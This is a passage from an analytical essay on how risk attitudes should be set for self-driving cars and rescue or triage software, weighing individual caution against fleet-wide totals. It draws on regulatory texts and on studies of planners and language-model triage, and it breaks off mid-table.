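For rare events, even a tiny correlation can matter. Suppose the software estimates the chance of the two-person crash at 0.1%, but the true figure, which is the same in every lane case, is equally likely to be 0.05% or 0.15%. The correlation between any two cases is then about 0.00025. Over 100,000 cases, changing lanes still causes 200 deaths on average, but the actual number will be close to 100 or 300. Compared with independent cases, the chance of more than 250 deaths rises from 0.7% to nearly 50%, and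 the chance that changing lanes kills more people than staying rises from one in 10,000 to about one in four.

These examples assume that the designer's estimate is right on average, but it could be consistently too high or too low. If the true chance of the crash were 0.2%, changing lanes would cause 400 deaths, and a risk-neutral designer who knew this would keep the cars in lane. A policy for the whole fleet would repeat such an error in every car.

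A shared error is also easier to correct if somebody notices it. A regulator doesn't have to commit to one policy for all 100,000 cases. After 50 rescues, the service could usually tell a 34% success rate from a 66% one and change its policy. Crashes in lane cases are much rarer. After 10,000 cases, there would have been about 5 crashes at one of the two possible crash rates and about 15 at the other, so the evidence would come slowly and people would die while it accumulated.

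### Caution about the total

If the results are perfectly correlated, the regulator is choosing between saving 100 people for certain and an even chance of saving 300 or nobody. This is the dispatcher's choice with 100 times as many people. If the dispatcher may reasonably take the sure rescue, it is hard to see why the regulator shouldn't be allowed to do the same.

When cases are moderately correlated, a regulator deciding many of them has to be more cautious than a dispatcher deciding one before preferring the sure rescue. With the risk function p^k, where a higher k means more caution, the dispatcher takes the sure rescue once k exceeds about 1.58. A regulator deciding 100 cases with a correlation of 0.1 takes the sure rescues only once k reaches about 4. If the 100 cases are independent, k has to exceed 1,000. Shared errors therefore make it reasonable for a fairly cautious regulator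 to choose the sure rescues, but a mildly cautious one should still choose the gamble.

Some of this caution may be ambiguity aversion, the dislike of betting on unknown odds. A regulator who doesn't know whether the crash rate is 0.05% or 0.15% could reduce that uncertainty by testing the software before choosing a policy.

Wilkinson defends caution in decisions that are rare and have very high stakes, such as whether a government should go to war. That argument supports caution in a policy for a national fleet mainly when the machines share errors. If the cases are independent, the regulator can predict the total across them quite accurately however high the stakes are, even though a regulator may approve only a few such policies in a career.

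The formula r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)^c, with c = 0.5, made both machines cautious in single cases, but it soon stops favoring the cautious option when the regulator applies it to totals across many cases. The two lane options are about equal at 100 independent cases, and changing lanes is better beyond that. At 100,000 cases, the regulator would regard staying in lane as at least as bad as 312 certain deaths, and changing lanes as at most as bad as 214.

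A regulator using a curved scale has to decide whether to apply it to the fleet's total deaths or to each crash. Suppose the badness of n deaths is n². Applied to the total, this scale strongly favours changing lanes, because 200² is much less than 300². If the scale is applied to each crash, a crash that kills two people has a badness of 4, so over 100,000 cases the expected badness is 300 for staying in lane and 400 for changing. The cars should then stay in lane, however many there are.

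Someone could hold the per-crash view without being averse to risk. For example, a crash that kills a couple may orphan their children, while two crashes that each kill one parent from different families would not. Thoma's cases exclude such differences, but repetition doesn't cancel them out, so a real regulator would have to decide whether they exist and how much they count.

### Whether lives can be pooled

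Samuelson's colleague could make up for a loss on one toss with a win on another because both results were his, but the people left at Accident 1 gain nothing when a team saves three strangers elsewhere.

Samuelson distinguished adding risks from dividing them. An insurer that covers twice as many ships also doubles its largest possible loss. Dividing the risk among the insurer's owners protects each of them. He suggested that the colleague should have asked for 100 bets of $2 against $1, which would have divided the original risk instead of multiplying it.

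People can share a risk of death, though not a death itself. Before any accident happens, a rescue policy slightly changes the risk that each resident faces. This is why the veil-of-ignorance calculation favours the gamble, even for a single emergency. The aggregation argument further assumes that a life saved in one place can make up for a life lost in another. Zhao makes a similar assumption about adding up value across people and acknowledges that it is controversial.

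Experiments suggest that many people don't combine results for different patients the way they combine their own winnings. With money, people usually accept good bets more readily when they will play them several times, especially if they can see the distribution of possible totals. People who don't see that distribution can overestimate the chance of an overall loss, as business students did when they considered gambles played 5 or 50 times.

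Donald Redelmeier and Amos Tversky reported a similar effect for a single patient in 1992. Doctors and students were more willing to recommend a risky but on average beneficial treatment for chronic knee pain if the patient would have it repeatedly. But in their 1990 study, students were more likely to recommend a risky treatment to one woman with a blood condition than to many women with it. People who reasoned as Thoma's regulator does would have favoured the treatment more for the group.

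Later researchers mostly found no difference. Michael DeKay and colleagues (2000) repeated the question about the blood condition with enough participants to detect the original effect, but did not find it. When they improved the wording of the answers, participants were slightly more willing to treat the group. Hux, Levinton and Naylor (1994) found no evidence that doctors were more or less willing to prescribe a drug to one patient than to recommend it in a guideline.

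A ranking task gave much the same result. Sixty-nine doctors and medical students and 99 undergraduates ranked ten options: nine imaginary flu vaccines and no vaccine. Every vaccine gave a better average result than no vaccine, but each could cause a reaction twice as bad as flu. Some participants chose for one patient and others for 1,000. The average rank of no vaccine, with 10 the worst, was about 8.4 for one patient and 8.2 for 1,000, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

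DeKay and Kim (2005) suggested that these results are mixed because repetition changes people's choices only when they regard the outcomes as interchangeable, so that a good result can compensate for a bad one. Money won and lost by the same person is interchangeable, but the health of different patients may not be. DeKay and Kim found no significant difference between choices for one patient and choices for a group.

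A regulator therefore can't expect people to become risk neutral just because a survey question mentions thousands of cars. The result is weaker evidence against the aggregation argument itself, because participants were judging treatments and weren't comparing totals as far apart as 200 and 300 deaths. Researchers could test Thoma's intuition more directly by showing people the likely range of deaths under each lane policy and asking which they would choose.

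### Whether designers and users should count every case

Thoma argues for the wide view on the grounds that a designer's decision determines what happens in thousands of emergencies. A designer who copied a cautious driver's attitude to risk would have to ignore consequences that are almost certain.

However, people who make many decisions for others don't always have to add up the results. A lawyer with 100 clients may know that taking every case to trial would almost certainly win more in total than settling. The lawyer should still advise a cautious client to settle, because that client would bear the loss and get none of the other clients' winnings. A manufacturer could apply the same reasoning to an owner alone in a car on an icy road.

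The comparison fails in the lane case because the car's owner doesn't bear the risk. A designer who ignored the total would accept about 100 extra deaths in every 100,000 cases to follow a risk attitude that the victims may not share. Staying in lane already adds 0.001 expected deaths in each single case, but that number is easier to dismiss than the total for the fleet.

Zhao argues that individuals should also treat their decisions as part of a larger series. Suppose ten hikers are trapped by an avalanche, and you can either save four for certain or take a 50% chance of saving all ten. Many people would save the four. But if such choices arose many times, nearly everyone would want rescuers to take the gamble. Zhao concludes that each rescuer should follow the policy they would want for the whole series, even though they will make only one of the choices.

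The series could consist of all the risky moral choices in one person's life. These don't need to be alike, so it wouldn't matter that a driver faces the lane case only once. But Zhao accepts that the argument can fail when one choice has much higher stakes than all the others combined, or when someone has few choices left. A choice on the road that could kill somebody might well outweigh all the other moral risks an ordinary owner takes.

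Zhao's other series includes everyone's choices. If all owners keep their cars in lane, their choices add up to a policy that nearly all of them would reject. An owner who wants other people's cars to change lanes while their own stays is asking for an exemption, which Zhao argues is unjustified because every other owner is in the same position. This is a good objection to that owner, but it has less force against someone who would be content for every car to stay in lane, knowing the likely harm.

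Thoma is more permissive towards individuals. In her seminar, she said that a lone driver or rescue coordinator can plausibly consider a choice in isolation, because it doesn't affect the results or probabilities of anyone else's choices. On her view, an owner is allowed to remain cautious even if a regulator isn't.

Zhao also restricts the argument to options that break no moral constraints, including constraints against actively imposing a risk of harm. A dispatcher who chooses between two rescues endangers nobody, so the argument can apply. In the lane case, the car endangers somebody whichever lane it takes. An owner may think it is worse to steer danger towards two people than to leave it where it was. This is a moral objection to changing lanes, and it is the same whether the choice arises once or 100,000 times.

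## What each approach implies for crash decisions

Across 100,000 independent lane cases, an average of 300 people die if every car stays in its lane and 200 if every car changes lanes. The design determines how many cars do each.

### Four designs for the lane case

With a user setting, if a share s of owners choose to stay in lane, the expected number of deaths is 300s + 200(1 − s) = 200 + 100s. If 60% choose to stay, it is 260. The factory default affects s. If every new car changes lanes by default and only one owner in ten alters the setting, the expected number of deaths is 210, even if most of the other owners would have preferred to stay.

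A typical-judgement policy gives every car the majority's answer, so a small shift in opinion can have a large effect. If 51% of the public want cars to stay in their lane, 300 people die on average under this policy, compared with 251 if people each set their own cars. If only 49% want cars to stay, 200 people die under the policy and 249 with user settings. User settings therefore lead to fewer deaths than the policy when the majority wants cars to stay, and more when the majority wants them to change lanes.

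Under a risk-neutral aggregate policy, every car changes lanes.

The cautious default, which Thoma adapts from Buchak's principle, gives the car the most risk-averse attitude that is still reasonable. What the car then does depends on the formula used. It stays in its lane on the curved scale with b = 2, but changes lanes at any reasonable setting of the risk function p^k. Two manufacturers could therefore both follow the principle and still differ by 100 deaths.

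| Design | Who sets the attitude | What the cars do | Expected deaths per 100,000 cases | Whom a victim's family could hold to account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User setting | each owner | a share s stay, the rest change lanes | 200 + 100s | the owner, or the company that offered the choice |
| Typical-judgement policy | a regulator, following a survey | all do what the majority prefers | 300 or 200 | the regulator |
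| Aggregate policy | a regulator or manufacturer | all change lanes | 200 | the regulator or manufacturer |
| Cautious default | a designer, on the owner's behalf | all stay or all change, depending on the formula | 300 or 200 | the designer's company |

If users set the risk attitude of their own cars, a dead pedestrian's family could blame the owner for choosing a setting that kept the car in its lane. But where the law makes a company responsible for the car's driving, as in Britain, the company could have to answer for a decision it chose to leave to the owner.

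Under a typical-judgement policy, the survey respondents are not accountable to anyone, so a victim's family would have to challenge the regulator's decision to follow their judgements. Under an aggregate policy, the regulator can show its calculation to the family of someone who died after a lane change. That may be little comfort, because the self-driving car posed no danger to that person until it changed lanes. The designer of a cautious default has the hardest explanation to give, because they must tell a pedestrian's family that the car stayed in its lane out of respect for the risk attitude its owner might have, even though the owner was in no danger.

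### When the passenger shares the danger

Thoma made the self-driving car's passenger safe in both lanes. Suppose instead that the crash that kills both people in the other car also has a 50% chance of killing the passenger. Over 100,000 cases, the average results are:

| | Pedestrians killed | People in other cars killed | Passengers killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cars stay | 300 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
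| All cars change lanes | 0 | 200 | 50 | 250 |

A risk-neutral car still changes lanes. But staying in its lane now protects the passenger completely, so a selfish owner has a reason to ask for a cautious car. If all owners ask for one, they save 50 passengers and cause 100 more deaths among everyone else.

Nobody could tell from the risk setting why an owner chose it. On the curved scale, the car now stays in its lane once b exceeds about 1.19, down from 1.58, because the worst result has risen from two deaths to three. A risk-neutral owner who values their own life above two strangers' lives would also want the car to stay. The law might forbid that owner from choosing a selfish position on the ethical knob but let them get the same result by choosing a cautious risk setting.

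The two motives would lead to different choices if staying in lane, rather than changing lanes, endangered the passenger. Suppose a fallen tree replaces the pedestrian, and staying in lane carries a 0.3% chance of killing only the passenger. Changing lanes still carries a 0.1% chance of killing two people in the other car but is now safe for the passenger. An owner who sincerely wants to avoid a double death should accept the higher risk to themselves and stay in lane, while a selfish owner would want the car to change lanes.

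A manufacturer could ask owners about both versions, but they might work out which answers protect them. A safer method would be to run each setting through many simulated situations and compare the passenger's risk with everyone else's. If a "cautious" setting consistently protected the passenger by putting other people at greater risk, a regulator could refuse to allow it, whatever the owner's motive for choosing it.

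### Robotaxis and passengers who disagree

A robotaxi company could let passengers choose a risk setting in its app, but the passenger may not be the relevant user. In Thoma's lane case, the passenger has no more at stake than a bystander. Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), a panel appointed by the transport minister, held that manufacturers and operators are accountable for driverless systems in normal use.

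If the operator counts as the user, a "user setting" becomes one company's policy for its whole fleet. The company will face many crash decisions, so the aggregation argument applies to it much as it does to a regulator. Rival companies could still choose different policies, and a pedestrian's risk would then depend on which company's taxi was approaching.

A company that let its passengers choose would need a rule for when they disagree. Suppose none of the passengers is in danger, 40% of people want the car to stay in its lane, each taxi carries three passengers, and their opinions are independent. If the person who booked the ride decides, 40% of the taxis stay and the expected number of deaths is 240 per 100,000 cases. If the majority decides, about 35% stay and the expected number falls to 235. If the company follows the most cautious passenger, about 78% stay and the expected number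 rises to 278. These differences come only from the company's rule, since the passengers' opinions are the same in all three cases.

The number of passengers also matters when they share the danger. Suppose the crash in the other lane has a 50% chance of killing each person in the taxi. Changing lanes then causes fewer deaths on average than staying if the taxi is empty or carries one person, the same number if it carries two, and more if it carries three. A risk-neutral fleet would therefore need a count of the people in each taxi, and its decision about the same pedestrian would sometimes depend on that count.

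### How current planners distribute risk

No planner described in published research asks its owner about the lane case, but several of them distribute risk between the car and other road users. Geisslinger and colleagues' ethical planner combines four considerations into its penalty for risk:

- the average risk across all road users
- the average difference in risk between each pair of road users
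- the greatest harm that any road user could suffer, however unlikely it is
- a discount on the risk to road users who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule

The team estimated harm from American crash records, using the speeds and masses of those involved, the collision angle and the point of impact. They deliberately left out age and gender. If every available path exceeds the maximum acceptable risk, the planner chooses a path based only on risk, not speed or comfort.

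In the lane case, this planner would change lanes, because that gives a lower average risk and smaller differences in risk between road users. The third consideration concerns the greatest harm to any one road user, which is death in either lane, so despite looking cautious, it doesn't treat a crash that kills two people as worse than a crash that kills one. A maximum acceptable risk of 0.2% per road user would also rule out staying in the lane, because the pedestrian's risk is 0.3%.

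The published harm model has no input for how many people a vehicle carries. If the other car held four people and a crash would kill them all, the planner would still change lanes, even though changing lanes would cause 400 deaths per 100,000 cases and staying would cause 300. German participants in Krügel and Uhl's study wanted cars to keep further away from vehicles carrying more people.

The penalty for unequal risk can also lead the planner to raise one person's risk without lowering anyone else's. For example, a scene might have only two road users, the car's passenger and a cyclist. On one path, the passenger's risk is 0.1% and the cyclist's is 0.3%. On the other, both face 0.3%. With equal weights on the average and the difference, the first path scores 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 and the second scores 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. If the paths are otherwise alike and nobody is responsible for the danger, the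 planner takes the second because its score is lower, which triples the passenger's risk. With two road users, this can't happen if the difference has less than half the weight of the average.

Geisslinger and colleagues used equal weights in their own tests, so this worry applies to those tests. Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo object that the planner uses some ethical principles out of context and that the principles can directly conflict.

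The team compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which minimised only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk. They ran 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, since most of the other risks were close to zero. The ethical planner's car faced about as much risk as the selfish planner's, but other road users faced much less, especially pedestrians and cyclists.

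The crashes in the simulations gave weaker support. Pedestrians and cyclists suffered about as much harm under the ethical planner as under the selfish one. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. The simulated road users also didn't react to the car, so the team couldn't test the discount for responsibility.

The team left the final weights and the maximum acceptable risk open. They called user choice important, but also wanted all road users to agree on the values. These aims conflict when the setting affects other people. In their example, a higher maximum risk would let a car overtake cyclists when it could have waited behind them, so the cyclists have as much reason as the owner to care where that maximum is set.

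Tolksdorf and colleagues object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's point of view. A lorry and a small car face different harm in the same collision, and two road users can differ in how well they predict each other. For example, a self-driving car overtaking through another driver's blind spot may have its next move planned exactly, while that driver doesn't know the car is there.

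One planner for self-driving cars can minimise the car's own risk (egoistic), everyone else's risk (altruistic), or the average of the two (collective). Its developers compared these options in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at T-junctions, 71 where traffic merged, and 65 recorded on an American highway. They ran the altruistic and collective versions at three levels of uncertainty about how well other road users could predict the car. In one left turn, the egoistic car went ahead of an approaching vehicle, while the other two versions waited for it to pass.

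Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic version performed worst overall. It put the car at much greater risk but did not consistently protect others much better than the collective version did.

In these results, an owner who switched from the collective setting to the selfish (egoistic) one would cut their own risk by about 7% to 8% and raise the risk to each of the other road users by about 9% to 29%. A regulator would need this kind of comparison before allowing owners to make that choice.

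The exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the effect. Four fifths of the scenarios were T-junctions, and only 65 scenarios came from recorded traffic. The other vehicles didn't react to the car, although a real driver might brake or move over. The team set the other road users' uncertainty by hand because methods for estimating it are still at an early stage. The figures measure estimated risk rather than injuries.

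In the lane case, the egoistic version would assign both lanes the same risk, because its passenger is safe in either. It would probably stay in its lane, since it has a penalty for leaving its intended path. This would look like caution, but it would result from leaving out the risk to the three people in danger. The collective version would include their risks and change lanes, unless its path penalty was too large.

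Both teams define risk as probability multiplied by harm. They let designers change whose risk counts and how evenly to share it, but largely leave the planner risk neutral about harm.

### What official texts permit

The German commission accepted that designers may program cars to reduce the number of injuries. It prohibited "offsetting" victims against one another and any choice between them by age, gender or physical or mental condition. It also said that people who create the risks of traffic must not sacrifice those who don't. This rule favours changing lanes, because the people in the other car are taking part in motor traffic and the pedestrian is not.

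The commission reconciled these rules by noting that a programmer decides before knowing who the victims will be. At that point, a rule that minimises deaths can be in everyone's interest, as a vaccination programme can be even if it harms a few people. The commission required the programming to reduce the risk to every road user equally. Taken alone, the lane case doesn't meet this condition, because changing lanes protects pedestrians but endangers people in other cars. A car's programming as a whole could more plausibly meet it, though people who mostly drive and people who mostly walk would still benefit by different amounts.

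The commission could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only question is how many to save. Its phrase "the lowest possible number" of victims also doesn't settle the lane case, because a designer could take it to mean the fewest victims on average, which favours changing lanes, or the fewest in the worst case, which favours staying.

The commission was wary of letting either programmers or the state choose. It imagined a driver on a hillside road who must either drive off a cliff or risk killing children ahead. If software decides, someone else has settled in advance whether the driver dies, and the commission feared a paternalistic state that prescribed the "correct" answer. But it wanted to balance personal freedom against other people's freedom and safety, and it did not conclude that owners should choose freely. In Thoma's lane case, only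 other people's safety is at stake.

In its 2020 report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, the European Commission's expert group recommended that no category of road user, such as pedestrians or car passengers, be at greater risk from self-driving cars than from conventional driving. Each new model or software update would have to meet this standard, and benefits such as less congestion could not make up for more injuries.

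Applied to the lane case alone, this recommendation would block almost any change. Suppose 60% of human drivers stay in lane:

| | Pedestrians killed | People in other cars killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers, 60% staying | 180 | 80 | 260 |
| All self-driving cars stay | 300 | 0 | 300 |
| All self-driving cars change lanes | 0 | 200 | 200 |

An aggregate policy would save 60 lives but kill 120 more people in other cars. Any share other than 60% would leave one of the two groups worse off. The recommendation therefore works only across all of a car's driving, where fewer crashes of other kinds could outweigh the extra risk to car occupants.

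The expert group also suggested using self-driving cars to correct existing inequalities. If cyclists suffer more than their share of deaths for the time they spend on the road, cars could slow down near them or give them more space, as long as other groups don't become less safe. The group wanted a car's behaviour in dilemmas to follow from these everyday principles instead of a separate crash rule, and it recommended involving the public in working out the details.

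Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim to make self-driving cars at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers, and roads safer than they would be without these cars. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed ten such principles in June. One is that a car should keep risk low for the people inside and outside it, without a "disproportionate increase in risk" for any one group. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government expects to implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026).

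The Department for Transport reasons that if each car behaves like a careful and competent driver, the cars together will be equally safe. This is sensible for most driving, but it doesn't identify the safest policy in the lane case. If careful drivers may reasonably stay in lane, a fleet that copied them could pass the test and still cause 100 more deaths per 100,000 cases than a risk-neutral fleet. The Act does at least direct the government's attention to overall safety, because it aims for safer roads and requires an annual report on the performance of self-driving cars.

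The proposed principles do not include a personal risk setting. The Department makes the regulated organisation responsible for ensuring that the car follows them, so a company that offered such a setting would have to make sure every option complied.

On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a structured argument, with evidence, that their system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes a shared method for checking these systems, meant to keep countries from setting conflicting rules.

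GlobalAutoRegs lists the new rules as UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. It has also published minutes of a first workshop on applying them, held in October. A UN regulation takes effect in every participating country that hasn't objected or declined to apply it, according to a United Nations notice (2026). The Department for Transport expected the new UN regulation to take effect in early 2027.

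The UN standard is also a level of safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver could choose either lane, so a manufacturer can't use this comparison to decide which risk attitude to build in. A manufacturer can still argue that changing lanes is safer on average, and a regulator can ask for that calculation.

### How much dilemmas matter

Many researchers think the debate about self-driving cars has focused too much on dilemmas. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) summarises an objection by Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids, who argue that the trolley problem is a poor model for traffic because its outcomes are certain and its choice is sudden, while a real car manages changing probabilities over time. The European expert group described dilemmas as rare and not the most urgent safety problem.

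This objection is strong against the Moral Machine's scenarios, in which someone was certain to die. It is weaker against the lane case, where the risks are small and everyone will probably survive. But the lane case still presents two fixed options at one moment. A real car could have slowed down as soon as it detected someone stumbling, and might then never have faced the choice. The German commission wanted designers to prevent dilemmas through defensive driving, better brakes and safer roads.

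Good ordinary driving could also save far more people than the best crash rule. Over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Waymo's cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to peer-reviewed research by Waymo that the Department for Transport cites. This result comes from one company's cars in American cities, so it may not apply elsewhere. But if situations like the lane case are rare, no policy for them could produce such a large reduction.

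The philosopher Patrick Lin, by contrast, argues that ordinary driving decisions, such as how hard to brake, how much distance to leave and how to pass a cyclist, are moral choices too, because they determine how much risk each person bears. A car that moves left to give a cyclist more room comes closer to oncoming traffic, and one that waits behind the cyclist delays its passenger.

*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes a test in which a planner controlled a car behind a cyclist on a two-way road, with heavy traffic in the opposite lane. The planner kept its distance and didn't overtake. In a left turn across oncoming traffic, it kept the risk lower than the planners it was compared with did.

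An invented example shows how such choices add up. Suppose passing a cyclist 30 centimetres closer adds a 1 in 100 million chance of killing the cyclist. In the lane case, staying instead of changing lanes adds one expected death per 1,000 cases, so 100,000 close passes add as much expected harm as one decision to stay in the lane. An owner whose car passes ten cyclists a day for 30 years would make about 110,000 passes, while most owners will never face the lane case.

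Over those 30 years, a single owner's car is only about one in 1,000 more likely to kill a cyclist, so the owner will almost certainly never see any harm from the extra risk. A million such cars would kill about 1,100 more cyclists over the same period. An owner's view and a regulator's therefore differ just as sharply in everyday driving as in emergencies.

Pure risk aversion matters less in everyday driving, however. If each manoeuvre could kill at most one person, every formula for caution ranks the one less likely to kill as better, or at least no worse. The formulas can produce different rankings when one manoeuvre could kill more people than another, or when the planner weighs a tiny chance of death against a nearly certain delay. Much of the everyday question is how much weight other people's safety should get against the passenger's safety and time. A user setting for following distance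 or passing room mostly controls that balance.

Dilemmas remain useful for testing planners, because a designer can vary one detail and see whether the decision changes. For example, putting four people in the other car shows that Geisslinger and colleagues' harm model ignores the number of occupants, which would be hard to notice in ordinary traffic. But a regulator who wants to know how a fleet distributes risk will learn more from everyday driving. The cars could record how closely they pass each cyclist and how much room they leave for oncoming traffic, giving the regulator thousands of measurements a day.

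## What each approach implies for rescue coordination

If "the user" sets the risk attitude, it is harder to say who should decide for a rescue-coordination system than for a car. A car's owner chose the car and often shares its danger, but a dispatcher usually didn't choose the rescue software and works safely in a control room. The user could be the dispatcher on duty, the local authority that runs the centre, or the person in danger.

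### Who the user is

Wilson, Roach and colleagues (2026), in *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch*, studied a control room where AI may soon help with such decisions. The Welsh Ambulance Service receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day. A clinician and an allocator watch the list of calls for patients who would benefit from a critical care team, and send one out about 15 times a day. Wilson and colleagues want to know whether AI could improve these decisions and make them less variable.

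Software that copied the risk attitude of whoever was on duty would preserve some of that variation. Suppose the day clinician would choose the sure rescue in Thoma's case and the night clinician would choose the gamble. The person at Accident 1 would then be certain to live during the day shift and certain to die during the night shift. If emergencies were equally common on both shifts, that person would have a 50% chance of survival overall, and each of the three at Accident 2 would have a 25% chance. This amounts to a lottery between the victims with odds that nobody chose. Dispatchers have to live with the memory of people they couldn't save, which is a good reason to consult them about the policy, but it doesn't justify making someone's survival depend on who is on duty.

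Thoma counts local authorities that use health decision systems as low-level agents, like car owners. But an authority's setting binds everyone in its area, so it is already a policy for a small population. If one dispatch in a thousand posed a choice like Thoma's, the Welsh control room would face about five such choices a year and 50 in a decade. In the 50% version, always taking the gamble has a 19% chance of saving fewer people than always choosing the sure rescue over five cases, and less than a 1% chance over 50. An authority that looked ten years ahead would therefore have much the same reason as a national regulator to take the gamble. In the 34% version, the chance of saving fewer people is about 45% over either period, so even a decade of cases would give neither policy much advantage.

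The people in danger have the most at stake, but asking them during the emergency can't determine where the team should go, because each of them wants it to come to them. It is more useful to ask them as residents, before anyone knows who will need help. A resident who is equally likely to be any of the four victims has a better chance of survival if the team takes the gamble. Treating the person in danger as the user therefore still results in one policy for all residents.

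### How rescue services weigh chances

Search planners divide the terrain into areas. For each area, they multiply the probability that the missing person is there by the probability that a team would find them if they were. For example, a valley might have a 60% chance of containing a lost hiker and an 80% chance of detection, which gives a 48% chance of success. A ridge with a 40% chance of containing the hiker and a 90% chance of detection gives 36%, so the team searches the valley first. If it finds nobody, the probability that the hiker is in the valley falls to about 23%, and the team moves to the ridge. The team changes areas because the probabilities have changed, although this can look like hedging.

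With one missing person, this rule is risk neutral about lives if finding the person means saving them. A cautious planner would choose the same area, because there are only two possible results. The rule can go wrong when groups of different sizes are missing. A 48% chance of finding one hiker saves 0.48 people on average, while an 18% chance of finding a party of three saves 0.54. A cautious planner might still look for the lone hiker, but a planner using this rule would do so only because the formula leaves out the size of the party.

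Sending a second ambulance may get help to a patient sooner if traffic delays the first, but it leaves one fewer for other callers. In a simulated Hong Kong emergency in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026), the predicted journey was 712 seconds from one depot and 802 from another, but the simulated journeys took 932 and 792 seconds. Lin and colleagues worked with the city's Fire Services Department on software that estimates how much sooner a second ambulance could plausibly arrive and recommends that dispatchers send it only if the gain exceeds a threshold. In their tests, this reduced travel times and the risk of severe delays without using many more ambulances than the alternatives.

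The rule uses the largest plausible time gain instead of the average, so it isn't risk neutral about time. Suppose the second ambulance would arrive five minutes sooner in one traffic scenario out of 20 and no sooner in the rest. The average gain is 15 seconds, but the software would use five minutes if that scenario counted as plausible. The rule is therefore cautious on behalf of the current patient, while the threshold protects later patients. Whoever sets the threshold decides how much of later patients' ambulance cover to give up.

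A service can also be cautious about arrival times without being cautious about lives. Lin and colleagues cite a model in which a cardiac arrest patient has about a 49% chance of survival with immediate resuscitation and 22% after a four-minute delay. If another four minutes reduced survival by the same proportion, the chance would fall to about 10%. A 50% chance of no delay and a 50% chance of an eight-minute delay would then give an average survival of about 29%, compared with 22% for a certain four-minute delay. A dispatcher who was risk neutral about lives would choose the less predictable arrival, so a service that rewarded dispatchers for predictable arrival times could save fewer people.

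Mass-casualty triage often doesn't use probabilities. Under START, a widely used American method, responders first ask everyone who can walk to move to a separate area. Among the rest, anyone who still isn't breathing after a responder opens their airway gets the lowest priority, and anyone who is breathing very fast, has poor circulation or can't follow a simple command gets the highest.

Responders who use START give up on some people with little chance of survival so that they can reach others, which tends to save more lives. But they treat one patient in the most urgent group before three in the next, however much treatment could help each of them. START therefore doesn't match risk neutrality or any fixed degree of caution. It also wouldn't settle Thoma's case, since all four victims will die without help.

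Triage software based on language models has to weigh one error against another, even if nobody has specified how. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked several models to estimate the probability that patients in written cases needed emergency care and, separately, to decide whether to send each patient to an emergency department. From the two answers, they worked out how much worse each model treated a missed emergency than an unnecessary visit. These implied weights varied widely between models, and even between settings of the same model.

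The differences had serious consequences. An earlier study had found that the consumer service ChatGPT Health identified only 48% of clear emergencies and unnecessarily referred about 10% of other patients. The other models that Yamin and colleagues highlighted caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and unnecessarily referred 12% to 28% of other patients. When they told the model reportedly behind ChatGPT Health to treat a missed emergency as five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit, the share of emergencies it caught rose by roughly half. Some models followed such instructions closely, while Anthropic's Claude models adjusted in the right direction, but less than requested.

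A service that counts a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral should refer anyone whose chance of having an emergency is above 1 in 11, or about 9%. The threshold is low entirely because of how the service weighs the two errors, so a risk-neutral service with the same weights would use it too. Yamin and colleagues argue that no set of weights is right everywhere, since a crowded city hospital and a remote clinic may reasonably differ. This is a good argument for letting an authority adjust the weights to local conditions, but not for letting each dispatcher set them, because those conditions don't change with the dispatcher on duty.

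Other systems only assess casualties. DARPA (2025), the US defence research agency, described robots in its Triage Challenge that work with medics to find and assess the injured. *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage* (2025) presents software for the same competition. Its developers want the software to remain a supporting tool for expert responders. Better assessment makes the probabilities more accurate, but someone still has to decide whom to help first.

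### Triage software matched to one person

DARPA has also funded software designed to decide as a particular medic would. Its In the Moment programme concerns decisions on which trusted experts disagree and no answer is clearly right. DARPA (2022) planned to score how closely an algorithm's decisions matched a person's, and to test whether a closer match made people more willing to hand decisions over. DARPA (2023) assigned separate teams to measure people's attributes, build the software and run the evaluation.

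Some of this work treats risk aversion as an attribute to match. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 triage scenarios about six attributes, including fairness, following protocol and risk aversion, which they defined much as Thoma does. Each possible answer represented a high or low level of an attribute, and the researchers told a language model which level to follow.

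In one of the eight scenarios about risk aversion, six wounded soldiers arrive at a field hospital. A medic can treat three personally, giving them a high chance of survival, and leave three to an inexperienced colleague, giving them a low chance. Or the medic can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance. Hu and colleagues labelled the first option risk averse. The scenario gives no numbers, but if high, moderate and low meant 90%, 50% and 10%, the label would fit, because both options would save three people on average and the first would have the narrower spread. The model they had told to be risk averse chose the first option. The stated reason was that treating all six together would probably lower the overall survival rate, which would lead a risk-neutral medic to make the same choice.

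Matching worked fairly well overall. The best model chose the requested answer 83% of the time for high levels of the attributes and 86% for low levels, compared with about 50% without instructions. Risk aversion was one of the harder attributes. A year later, Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues (2025), in *ALIGN*, tested newer models on the same scenarios:

| Model told to show high or low risk aversion | Requested answer chosen |
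|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50% |
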